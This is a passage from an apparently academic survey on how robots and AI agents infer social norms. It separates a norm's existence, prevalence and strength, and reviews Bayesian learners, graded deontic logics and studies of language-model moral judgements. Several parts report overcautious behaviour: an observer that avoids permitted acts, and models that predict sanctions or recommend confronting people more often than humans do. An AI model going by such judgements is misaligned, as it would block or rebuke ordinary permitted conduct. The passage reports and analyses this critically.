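Tan later worked with Ninell Oldenburg on agents that learn many norms at once. Their 2024 paper, *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, uses a Markov game, in which several agents act at each step and the next state depends on the current state and their actions. The agents eat apples, which regrow more slowly when few are left nearby or when the river gets dirty. Some agents look like cleaners and others like farmers. The experienced agents follow rules such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory" and "if you are a cleaner, clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty".

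A newcomer starts with a list of 68 candidate norms and gives each a probability of 0.05. It watches the other agents and raises a norm's probability when they behave in ways that would be more likely if the norm were in force. For example, if an agent walks past an apple on a neighbour's land, the norm against taking such apples becomes more probable, because an agent that only wanted apples would have eaten it. Like Tan and Ong's participants, the newcomer assumes that everyone shares the same norms, so it can combine evidence from all the agents it sees.

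Oldenburg and Tan define an agent's reward as its ordinary reward minus the expected cost of violating norms. For each norm that an act would break, the expected cost is the norm's probability multiplied by the cost of violating it. Like the calculation for norm B, this formula represents probability and cost separately.

However, working with every possible combination of 68 norms is impractical, so the agents in the experiments use one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm whose probability is at least 0.95 and ignores the others. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again.

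The penalty for a violation doesn't vary either. Breaking any prohibition carries a penalty of 1, equal to the value of an apple, and fulfilling any obligation earns 1. The formula allows each norm to have its own penalty, but agents don't learn these penalties by watching one another. The penalty also represents an agent's own motivation to comply, not the community's demand.

The definition of a norm can exclude a weak norm even earlier. Oldenburg and Tan define the probability of a norm as the probability that all agents will comply with it at least a certain share of the time. If that share is 90%, a norm that 60% of agents follow doesn't count as a norm.

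Oldenburg and Tan tested whether a newcomer could learn five norms from three experienced agents in 300 steps. Averaged over 13 runs, it learned most of them, but its confidence that farmers must pay cleaners reached only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. Oldenburg and Tan point out that the newcomer often mistook a norm that was hard to satisfy for one that didn't exist. A robot could make the same mistake about a strict tray-return norm if the rack is far away.

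The newcomer also learned norms that nobody held. At the end of the 300 steps it had accepted 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. One false norm forbade moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The cleaners kept the river cleaner than that, so nobody moved in those conditions. The newcomer also accepted several overlapping versions of the same rule with different thresholds, because it judged each candidate separately.

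In another experiment, old agents died and new ones replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the population gradually forgot its obligations. Oldenburg and Tan give two reasons. Obligations apply to particular roles, so newcomers see fewer examples, and agents that sample their norms often abandon an obligation halfway through.

The second reason is that uncertainty about a norm can make the norm look weak. An agent that gives an obligation a probability of 0.6 obeys it about 60% of the time. The other agents assume that everybody knows the norms for certain, so they take this partial compliance as evidence that the obligation doesn't exist. They then lower their own probabilities and comply less.

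Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of these experiments. They note that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it, and they suggest varying the strength of sanctions to study the two effects. An agent could also use that strength to learn a separate cost for each norm.

### Odds against there being no norm

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) had already used both compliance and sanctions to identify norms in simpler settings, with a method based on odds. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues published the full version under the same title in 2016. Earlier methods had relied on sanctions alone, which are rare when people comply, or on compliance alone, which is misleading when people break the norm.

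In their simulation, agents travel through a network of 35 points under hidden rules, such as never visiting a certain point or always going from one point to another. An observer sees the routes and any sanctions. For each of almost 2,000 candidate norms, the observer tracks the odds that the norm holds against the hypothesis that there are no norms. It uses odds because probabilities would require a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true, and norms don't form such a list. For example, if only two routes lead from a point, a ban on one has the same effect as an obligation to take the other.

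The observer assumes fixed rates, which in the experiments are 0.99 for the chance that someone notices a violation, 0.99 for the chance that a witness sanctions it, and 0.01 for the chance of a sanction for some unrelated reason. At these rates, a violation followed by a sanction multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and a violation without one divides them by about 50.

As in the cafeteria, the observer can miss a weak norm. If people sanction fewer than about 46% of violations, the odds that the norm exists tend to fall with each violation, and the observer eventually concludes that there is no norm. The observer also treats all sanctions alike, so it can't learn from whether people respond with a frown or a fine.

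The method is nevertheless much better than its predecessors when agents break norms fairly often. With a 30% chance of violation, 67% of the journeys that the observer planned after seeing 20 examples complied with the real norms, compared with 5% and 0% for the two older methods. However, the observer obeys a fixed number of the highest-ranked candidates rather than deciding which norms exist, even if "no norm" is more likely than some of them. Cranefield and colleagues call this conservative, since it may lead an agent to avoid permitted acts.

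Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the odds method to real events. GDELT is a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They took a year of dealings between pairs of governments, sorted them into 513,906 sequences, and tested 1,640 candidate norms. Each norm required or prohibited one of 20 kinds of event, such as consulting, threatening or providing aid. Some applied only after another event.

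This version lets compliance differ between norms. Murali and colleagues count how often countries comply with each candidate norm and how often a violation leads to a sanction, which they define as an event in which one country disapproves of another, rejects it or reduces relations with it. Each norm therefore has three figures, and the table gives them for three of the top six norms.

| Candidate norm | Log odds against "no norm" | Compliance | Violations sanctioned |
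|---|---|---|---|
| Consult the other country | 75,355 | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| Consult in return after being consulted | 65,428 | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| Express an intent to cooperate | 21,551 | 3.2% | 0.4% |

The supposed norm that governments must consult one another is hard to call a norm under the definition of Malle and colleagues, which requires both compliance and demand. Three quarters of the sequences break it and hardly anyone objects, although the odds look like proof that it exists.

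The odds are so large mostly because there is so much data. Log odds of 75,355 over 513,906 sequences come to about 0.15 per sequence, so if the logarithms are natural, the norm makes a typical sequence only about 16% more probable. The comparison also uses only one statistical model of events without the norm, so strong odds may just show that this model misses a pattern. Murali and colleagues generated 58 artificial datasets from the model without norms, and the top norm didn't improve the fit in any of them. This shows that the real data contain something the model lacks, but not that the missing element is an obligation.

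Murali and colleagues distinguish normal from normative behaviour and call for social scientists to check their findings. They are somewhat encouraged that every norm they found had sanctions. But a sanction rate of 1% is weak support, because governments criticise one another for many reasons. The rate would need to be compared with how often governments criticise one another when nobody has broken the candidate norm.

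Even so, the three figures are worth recording. The odds concern whether the norm exists, the compliance rate concerns its prevalence, and the sanction rate is a rough guide to its strength. A robot could use the same counts in the cafeteria if it also recorded how severe each sanction was.

### Learning severity from punishment

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) examines how people interpret the severity of punishment. It describes imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and can punish the person harshly, mildly or not at all. Participants judged how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, and how selfish or biased against the person the authority was.

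In the first experiment, with 358 participants, people thought an act more wrong if the authority punished it, and more wrong still if the punishment was harsh. When the story described the authority as caring little about justice, punishment changed these judgements only a little over half as much as when the authority cared about justice. When participants already believed the act was harmless, punishment mainly convinced them that the authority was biased.

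Radkani and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an observer works backwards from the punishment to its causes. In the model, the authority weighs what it would lose by punishing, its feelings towards the person, and how well the punishment fits the wrong. The observer jointly updates beliefs about all of these and about how wrong the act was. A robot that hears Casey shout at Bailey needs a model of this kind, because the shout could mean that the norm is strict or that Casey dislikes Bailey. The method of Cranefield and colleagues allows for such private motives only through its fixed 1% chance of an unrelated sanction.

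The model comes close to learning the whole distribution over norm strength, since it represents both degrees of wrongness and its uncertainty about them. It has no separate hypothesis that the act breaks no norm, so the lowest point on the scale has to cover that case. It also represents how wrong the observer thinks the act is, which may differ from how much the community demands. A designer could adapt the model by adding a spike of probability at zero and asking about the community's demands instead.

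*Reading the Room* (2026), a study with language models, records enforcement and uncertainty separately, in words rather than probabilities. A newcomer program watches other programs that know a hidden rule of conversation. For each one, it records what that program seems to believe the norm is and, in a separate field, whether the program enforces it not at all, weakly or strongly. The newcomer also keeps a list of what it is still uncertain about.

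Such programs still have difficulty inferring norms from behaviour alone. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that anyone who studies norms among language models must make the programs' expectations observable, because similar behaviour can arise with or without a norm. *NormGym* (2026) found that agents' beliefs about a norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One agent held on to a false belief through 173 compliant moves by others that contradicted it, and gave it up only after its own violation. A single compliant act is often weak evidence, but 173 should have been enough to correct the belief. Human participants in the same task said that they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own experience.

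## Logics that give doubt and importance separate operators

A robot that keeps doubt and strength in separate fields still needs rules for drawing conclusions from them. Logicians have worked on such rules by extending deontic logic, the logic of duty. Its basic operator is O, and O(quiet) means "it is obligatory to be quiet". In the standard version, each possible world has a set of ideal alternatives in which people do everything they ought to do. O(quiet) is true in a world if people are quiet in all of its ideal alternatives, and false otherwise, so the formula by itself expresses neither doubt nor degree.

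### Two graded operators over a yes-or-no obligation

Dellunde and Godo, in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (2008), place a graded operator in front of the unchanged obligation operator O. The operator N, for necessity, expresses how important or preferred a norm is, and P expresses how probable it is. "NO(quiet) is at least 0.7" means that the obligation to be quiet has an importance of at least 0.7, and "PO(quiet) is at least 0.7" means that the obligation exists with a probability of at least 0.7.

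Both degrees measure the set of possible worlds in which O(quiet) is true, but they combine differently. Probabilities (P) add up when two sets of worlds don't overlap, whereas the necessity (N) of two claims together is the smaller of their two degrees. If the obligation to be quiet has degree 0.9 and the obligation not to eat has degree 0.3, the obligation to do both has a degree of exactly 0.3 under N. Under P it can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3. The lower limit is 0.2 because the two sets of worlds must overlap by at least 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2.

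The minimum suits a ranking of norms, and Dellunde and Godo point out that only the order of the degrees matters in N. It doesn't suit a measure of harm, because N can't represent breaking two norms as worse than breaking one. Necessity measures come from possibility theory, where they usually express certainty, and Dellunde and Godo don't rule out readings other than preference. A designer who stores "NO(quiet) is 0.7" therefore still has to record whether the number means importance or doubt.

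Dellunde and Godo illustrate N with a company that must give premium customers a discount but must not give one on special orders. John is a premium customer who places a special order, so in ordinary deontic logic the two norms contradict each other. Suppose the norm about premium customers has degree 0.4 and the norm about special orders 0.7. The contradiction then has degree 0.4, the smaller of the two. Dellunde and Godo accept only conclusions with a higher degree than the contradiction, so John gets no discount.

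Degrees of 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same result. The procedure also discards every other norm at or below the level of the contradiction. For example, a robot at the till would drop a company norm of degree 0.3 that staff must thank customers, because of the dispute about John's discount. A norm of degree 0.7 also overrides any number of conflicting norms of degree 0.6, however much harm breaking them all would do.

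Dellunde and Godo illustrate P with a person with a disability who is choosing between two supermarkets. The law requires both to have an accessible entrance and forbids other customers to park in the reserved bays. He wants to know where people are more likely to comply, so Dellunde and Godo compare the values of PO(accessible entrance and free bays) for the two shops. But by their definitions, this is the probability that access and free bays are *obligatory*. The law covers both shops, so the probability is 1 for each, even if drivers respect the bays 90% of the time at one shop and 50% at the other.

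He needs the probability of an accessible entrance and free bays, with no O in the formula. The language doesn't allow this, because P can apply only to formulas in which every basic statement is inside an O. The discount example breaks the same restriction, since "premium customer" is outside any O. The paper's introduction also motivates P by the probability that agents comply with norms. A designer who followed the introduction would store prevalence, but one who followed the definitions would store existence doubt.

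Dellunde and Godo use N to attach degrees to norms, rather than making obligation itself fuzzy so that O(quiet) could be true to degree 0.7. They wanted to model how an agent attaches degrees to an institution's norms without reinterpreting the norms. This keeps every result of ordinary deontic logic. It also means that the method should work on top of other deontic logics, which is useful because the standard one has well-known paradoxes. However, a mild obligation and a strict one have the same formula, and only N distinguishes them.

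N and P can't be combined in one formula, however, because the paper defines them in separate languages. Its abstract mentions both as if they belonged to the same one. The language with N uses Gödel's fuzzy logic, and the language with P uses Łukasiewicz's. Neither operator can apply to a formula that already has a degree. Neither language can therefore express "This is probably a weak norm."

### The probability that one is obliged to be quiet

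*A Probabilistic Deontic Logic* (de Wit, Doder and Meyer, 2021) reuses the example of a newcomer in a library from the 2017 work on learned intervals. The formula w(O(quiet)) ≥ 0.9 means that the probability that one is obliged to be quiet is at least 0.9. A model consists of a set of states, each with a probability and its own complete deontic model. In the paper's example, four states have the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Being quiet is obligatory in all but the last, so the obligation has probability 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. An unqualified O(quiet) is true only if it holds in every state, so it is suitable only for norms that nobody disputes.

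They also prove that the logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always work out in finite time whether a formula could be true. A robot could use this to check its records for contradictions. For example, "being quiet is obligatory with probability at least 0.9" and "being quiet is forbidden with probability at least 0.2" can't both hold, because standard deontic logic doesn't let an act be obligatory and forbidden at once, and the probabilities add up to at least 1.1. The procedure lists the possible combinations of norms, gives each an unknown probability and solves the resulting inequalities.

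The extended version, *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms* (2023), shows that the memory needed for the check in this logic grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. This is no worse than for deontic logic without probabilities, though the check may still take a long time.

The extended version defines a permitted act as one that is neither forbidden nor obligatory, but one of its axioms makes every obligatory act permitted. Together, the definition and the axiom imply that an obligatory act is not obligatory, which is a problem for anyone who implements this version. The axiom needs the wider definition of "permitted" as "not forbidden".

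Dellunde and Godo's operator P put a probability on obligations in 2008, although De Wit and colleagues believe they are the first to propose logics for uncertain norms. De Wit and colleagues do add a second logic, also decidable, in which probabilities can apply to other people's probabilities. A robot can then be 90% sure that a visitor assigns a probability of at most 0.2 to the duty to be quiet, which gives it a reason to tell the visitor about the rule before rebuking him.

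Neither logic has degrees of obligation. The mild norm A would have probability 1 and the strict but rumoured norm B would have probability 0.2, but neither logic could record that B is stricter.

### Exceptions and uncertain facts

De Wit's poster *Rule rather than Exception* (2023) outlines a version that handles exceptions. Its agent notices that most people in a library are silent, then finds people talking inside a room. They may be allowed to talk there, they may not know the rule, or they may know it and not care. The nested probabilities can represent people who don't know the rule. People who knowingly ignore the rule provide evidence about its strength, but the framework has no operator for strength.

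The poster contrasts "normally, talking is permitted" with "I am uncertain whether talking is permitted". A robot can be certain of the first and still withdraw the conclusion that it may talk now, for instance when it sees an exam notice. An exception doesn't refute the second, because it describes the robot's own lack of knowledge. The framework can combine them as "normally I am uncertain whether talking is permitted". De Wit leaves open whether a norm with a probability of at least 0.8 should take precedence over one with at least 0.7. Like a fixed cut-off, such a rule would ignore how strict each norm is.

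In *A Probabilistic Deontic Argumentation Framework* (Riveret, Oren and Sartor, 2020), the norm is certain and the doubt concerns the facts that trigger it, so the probability expresses application doubt. In one example, a park bans vehicles unless there is an emergency. Sensors may or may not detect a vehicle at the entrance, and the evidence may point to an emergency, to no emergency, or to neither. Riveret and colleagues treat the six combinations as equally likely. The ban is in force only when the sensors detect a vehicle and the evidence points to no emergency, so its probability is 1/6, or 1/3 once a vehicle has been detected.

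Given a vehicle, entry is forbidden with probability 1/3, permitted with probability 1/3 and undecided with probability 1/3. The undecided third works like the uncommitted mass in Dempster-Shafer theory, and would put the probability of a ban between 1/3 and 2/3.

Riveret and colleagues want such figures to help decide, for example, whether to send an officer to the park. That decision also depends on how serious a violation is. Their example includes a fine, but they say its amount doesn't matter for their purposes. Some rules take precedence over others, but this ordering isn't numerical. They leave the link to decisions for future work.

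### Probabilities of norms that have a strength

Some recent logics combine parts of what the library robot needs. The logic in Engesser and Ciabattoni's *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) represents an agent's beliefs about facts and norms, and gives each norm a whole-number weight. In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass (weight 1), but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist.

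Belief in this logic is all or nothing, so the car either believes something, disbelieves it or considers it possible. It then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost. That cost is 2 for moving right and 1 for staying put, so the car stays. It would stay whether the chance of a cyclist was 1% or 99%, although at 1% the average cost of moving right is only 0.02. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the situations that the car considers possible need not be equally likely. This is a fair reason in a logic without probabilities, but rejecting averaging makes the problem of small probabilities worse. Under norm B, the library robot would stay out of the reading room however weak the rumour.

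The weights are also in a list outside the logic's formulas. An agent can consider it possible that a norm exists, but it can't be unsure how much the norm weighs.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) merges doubt and importance instead. Its logic makes the action with the best average outcome obligatory, and for now it treats all the outcomes an agent considers possible as equally likely. One of its examples is a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft against a flood, which saves either all ten or none, or block neither, which saves nine. Blocking one shaft saves five on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither. The obligation is the same whether the best action is much better than the alternatives or only slightly better. The rescuers are uncertain about where the miners are, not about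 which norms exist.

Cignarale builds on Lassiter, who argues that words such as "ought" express an expected moral value, which combines how good the outcomes are with how likely they are. If Lassiter is right, a robot can't infer norm strength directly from a person's "you ought to" and has to ask what the speaker is unsure about. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) covers obligations with exceptions but leaves ranking them by strength to future work.

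A language with both N and P would distinguish norm A (probability 1, importance 0.2) from norm B (probability 0.2, importance 1). But a robot that is unsure whether a rule is mild or strict also needs to assign probabilities to statements about strength. It could then represent and reason with a distribution over strength, like the one for the tray-return norm.

The models of de Wit and colleagues suggest a way to build such a language. De Wit and colleagues say their method should also work with other deontic logics, given changes to the deontic axioms and the models inside the states. A designer could replace the single "forbidden" with Malle's five levels, from F1, "at least frowned upon", to F5, "forbidden", and add axioms that each level implies the ones below it. "Talking is probably only frowned upon" would then be w(F1 talk and not F2 talk) ≥ 0.8. The proofs would need checking,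 but replacing one yes-or-no operator with five looks like a modest change.

A designer who wants finer degrees could instead put a model with Dellunde and Godo's N inside each state. A norm has one importance in each model, but its importance can differ between states, so the designer can assign probabilities to its possible values. Dellunde and Godo's logic also has an operator that turns "the importance is at least 0.7" into a yes-or-no statement, the form that the probabilities require.

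The five levels would also let the robot state its decision rule, because de Wit and colleagues allow sums of probabilities with whole-number multipliers. Suppose each level adds 2 to the harm of a violation, from 2 at the first level to 10 at the fifth. The expected harm of crossing the reading room is then 2 × [w(F1 cross) + w(F2 cross) + … + w(F5 cross)]. For norm A the first probability is 1 and the rest are 0, and for norm B all five are 0.2. The expected harm is therefore 2 for both, but the separate probabilities show that only norm B is in doubt. This formula is correct only if the steps between the levels are equal.

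## Language models that judge whether an action is acceptable

Instead of storing norms, a robot can ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The robot describes the scene, asks whether an action is acceptable, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "acceptable". This works in settings where nobody has written a rule. But the result is again a single number, and this time no designer has decided what it measures.

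Suppose a robot asks about speaking aloud to a reader in a library, and the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.6. As before, speaking is worth 3 more than fetching a printed slip, and the penalty is 10 for breaking a strict norm and 2 for breaking a mild one. If the 0.6 means a 40% chance of a strict ban, speaking is worth 3 − 4 = −1 on average, and the robot should check with the librarian first. If it means that 40 of 100 readers insist on silence, speaking is again worth −1, but asking the librarian would not change that, so the robot should fetch the slip. If it means that everyone mildly prefers quiet, speaking is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the robot should speak.

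The probability a model gives for "acceptable" is ambiguous because of how the model learns. In training, a model scores best when its probability for an answer equals the frequency of that answer after similar text. If writers disagree and 60% of them call talking in a library acceptable, the best probability is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if 60% of libraries allow talking and the description doesn't show which kind of library this is. A probability near 0.6 can also come from a rule so mild that writers choose almost at random between "fine" and "a bit rude".

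### Three separate scales

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), one of the main datasets on social norms, does record several of these quantities separately. It contains 104,000 everyday situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then labelled the rules on 12 attributes. The table shows three of the attributes, each with a five-point scale. A worker chooses one value from each column, independently of the others.

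| Judgment of the action | Cultural pressure | Expected agreement with the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Strong pressure against | Almost no one |
| Bad | Pressure against | 5–25% |
| Expected or OK | Discretionary | About 50% |
| Good | Pressure for | 75–90% |
| Very good | Strong pressure for | Over 90% |

Cultural pressure is the closest of the three to norm strength. Its wording is unfortunate, though, because the instructions explain "strong pressure against" as "Culture frowns upon this action", and Malle's participants ranked "frowned upon" as the weakest of the prohibitions he kept.

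Workers record the rule writer's judgment and show any disagreement in the agreement column, so the dataset can contain a harsh judgment that few people share. It has no column for the worker's own uncertainty, so a worker who has no idea how many people agree would probably choose "about 50%", which the instructions define as controversial.

When nearly everyone shares a judgment, pressure matches it, and worse actions carry stronger pressure against them. When a judgment is controversial, pressure varies widely. Some actions that workers labelled good or bad carry no pressure, and some neutral ones carry strong pressure. The pressure column therefore contains information that the other two lack, which fits the evidence that people separate the strength of a norm from agreement about it.

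One of the plots nevertheless merges two columns by multiplying the judgment, scored from −2 to 2, by the agreement, scored from 0 to 4. An action that everyone calls bad gets −1 × 4 = −4, and one that half of people call very bad gets the same score, −2 × 2 = −4. Forbes and colleagues offer the plot only as an illustration and admit that treating ordered labels as numbers is an abuse.

The labels are also noisy. Human raters scored how well actions fitted their labels, from 0 to 1. Actions drawn at random from the dataset, presumably with their original labels, scored 0.57 for judgment, 0.55 for agreement and 0.53 for pressure. Forbes and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL on the dataset, and the actions and labels it generated scored 0.51 for judgment, 0.36 for agreement and 0.45 for pressure.

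### One verdict from Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments, about 1.45 million of them from *Social Chemistry 101*. Delphi takes a description of an action and returns one verdict, such as "it's rude". From *Social Chemistry 101*, Jiang and colleagues used the rules, actions, situations, wording of the judgments, and the judgment scale, which they reduced from five levels to three (positive, discretionary, negative). They do not list cultural pressure or expected agreement among the fields they used.

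Delphi learned to answer yes or no from rules presented as statements to accept and their reversals presented as statements to reject. The Delphi paper doesn't describe filtering the rules by how many people were expected to agree with them, so a rule that half of people would dispute apparently gets the same "yes" as one that everybody accepts.

The wording of the verdicts is the only indication of a norm's strength, and it is unreliable. Delphi answers "it's wrong" both for killing a bear to please a child and for skipping work because you feel lazy. The automatic scoring does not reward getting the strength right. It sorts about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative, so "it's rude" counts as correct where the annotators wrote "it's wrong".

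*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the annotators on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Most of this accuracy concerns whether an action is acceptable. A test with 259 situations comes closer to measuring norm strength. Jiang and colleagues added context to simple actions and compared the change in Delphi's verdict with the change in people's. The direction always matched, but direction and size both matched in only 74.5% of cases.

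A single verdict doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Delphi returns "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find this unclean. Its training data came mainly from workers in the United States, and a robot in Delhi would get the verdict with no warning about this.

Some negative verdicts don't express norms, such as Delphi's "it's dangerous" for throwing a metal ball, which is a warning about injury. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's data mix moral judgments with medical advice and religious prescriptions, and that "should" may refer to a person's wishes or goals as well as to rules. *Social Chemistry 101* had a label that distinguished social norms from advice, but it isn't among the fields listed for Delphi's training either.

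### Uncertain models and divided people

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models moral scenarios with two possible actions and estimated how likely each model was to choose each action. In the clear scenarios, most models strongly favoured the action that common sense recommends, though several of the smallest were less certain. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but a few had clear preferences.

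This is encouraging, because a model that is uncertain only in hard cases could prompt a robot to be careful. But the experiment doesn't show what the uncertainty is about. A probability near 0.5 could reflect a lack of information, a balance of reasons, or a split among the people who wrote the training text. The probability also depends on how the question is asked. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused these scenarios and found that changing the type of question made answers much less consistent in the ambiguous cases.

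If the probability measured agreement, it should match the share of people who approve. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. They rewrote the posts and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini no longer recognised as coming from the forum, so that models could not just recall the replies. Each dilemma had an average of about 32 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They put each dilemma to ten models as many times as it had human verdicts, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the models with the share from people.

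The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the share among people by 0.25 on average. The models did well when people nearly all agreed and badly when people were divided. In the most divided dilemmas the GPT models were off by about 0.34, so a model could call an action acceptable 84% of the time when people were evenly split. A program that always answered 0.5 would have been off by no more than 0.1 in dilemmas where the majority was under 60%. The models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable", where people gave both.

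Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't improve on the best single models, and pooling the answers of different models reduced the average error only to 0.22. Supplying the values that people had mentioned in similar dilemmas helped much more, but a robot would need such data from its own community. A robot therefore can't estimate what share of a library's readers would accept an action by asking one model many times and counting the answers. Even a model that matched the Reddit verdicts perfectly would not measure how strong a norm is, because each verdict is only a yes or no.

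### How harshly models expect people to react

The strength of a norm shows in how people respond when someone violates it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had 871 people each rate three of 450 violations from *Social Chemistry 101*. Participants judged whether the act was inappropriate and whether it was wrong, then chose what an observer would do and should do. The options ranged from doing nothing or gossiping to confronting the violator or telling an authority. The observer could be a close friend or relative, an acquaintance or a stranger.

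People called 78% of the situations inappropriate and 73% morally wrong, yet the share of "do nothing" answers rose from 22% for close ties to 60% for strangers, so a stranger's silence is poor evidence that an act is harmless. This matters for a robot that infers norms in a cafeteria, where most of the people it watches don't know one another.

Rai and colleagues asked six models the same questions, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which newer versions have since replaced. All six predicted sanctions where people expected none, and their answers matched people's less well as the observer became more distant. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless rated how wrong the acts were much as people did. At least these two models estimated wrongness well but the reaction poorly, so a robot can't use one estimate in place of the other. The models' answers also varied less than people's,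 as in the Reddit study. Because some scenarios had only three human raters, the comparison shows overall tendencies better than it shows how people divide over a single act.

When the models were asked what an observer *should* do, their answers shifted from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. A robot that followed such a model's judgments would rebuke people too often.

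### Models that see the scene

Robots increasingly use models that accept images as well as text, and tests of how well these models understand norms mostly count correct verdicts. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on five norms. GPT-4o judged about 98.75% of the text cases and 92.5% of the image cases correctly, and all the models had more trouble with metanorms, the norms about how to respond to violations. The paper recommends a free model for robots that detect and punish violations. Such a robot would also need to know how severe a violation was, which accuracy at spotting violations doesn't measure. *EgoNormia* (2025) uses about 1,000 first-person video clips to check whether models agree with the human consensus about what to do. Such a test can't give a model credit for reporting that people disagree.

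*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER, a model made for robots, was better than GPT-4o-mini at detecting errors and competence in human-robot interactions but worse at detailed social judgments. Weiner and Korpan also warn that robots sharing a model share its errors. This applies to norms too, though the study isn't about them. If three robots consult the same model and each counts the others' answers as independent confirmation, a doubtful rule can look almost certain without any new evidence.

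### Four questions for a model

A robot builder can find out whether a model keeps the quantities apart by asking about them separately:

- Does this place have a norm against the action? (Yes or no.)
- Of 100 people who use the place, how many would endorse such a norm?
- If the norm exists, is a violation frowned upon, objectionable, unacceptable, barred or forbidden?
- What is the chance that your answer to the first question is right?

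The first answer is a plain yes or no so that all the doubt goes into the fourth.

No study described here includes questions on all four of judgment, pressure, agreement and confidence. Forbes and colleagues asked people about all of these except confidence. Rai and colleagues compared people and models on wrongness and reactions, and measured disagreement from the spread of answers instead of asking for an estimate.

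To test the model fairly, the builder should describe invented places and change one fact at a time. Across ordinary scenes, even a perfect model's four answers would be correlated, because strict norms tend to be well known and widely shared.

| Fact in the description | First version | Second version | Answer that should change most |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the source reports | There is a rule against talking | There is no such rule | Whether the norm exists |
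| Who the source is | The printed house rules | Somebody who visited once | How sure the model is |
| Survey of readers | 95 of 100 would support such a rule | 50 of 100 would | How many endorse it |
| Reported reaction to talkers | A disapproving look | Loss of the reader's card | How much people would mind |

With a rule, the last three facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 descriptions. Without a rule, only the source varies, which adds 2. Asking the model the four questions about each of these 10 descriptions, in three wordings each, takes 120 questions per place, or 2,400 for twenty places. Each question needs a new conversation, except the fourth, which has to follow the first.

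If the builder replaces the house rules with the one-time visitor as the source of the rule, the fourth answer should drop, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.6, and the third should stay at "forbidden". If the third changes to "frowned upon", the model is treating an uncertain rule as a mild one, and a robot that relied on it would cross the reading room despite a rumoured strict ban. If replacing the loss of a card with a disapproving look lowers the fourth answer, the model is treating a mild rule as an uncertain one, and the robot would keep asking the librarian about a rule it has already read in print. Small changes in the other answer are legitimate, since a severe penalty is some evidence that readers support the rule.

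The answers can vary independently and still be wrong. In real libraries whose rules the builder knows, the first answer should be right about 80% of the time when the fourth is 0.8. Readers can check the second and third answers by saying whether they endorse the rule and which word fits it.
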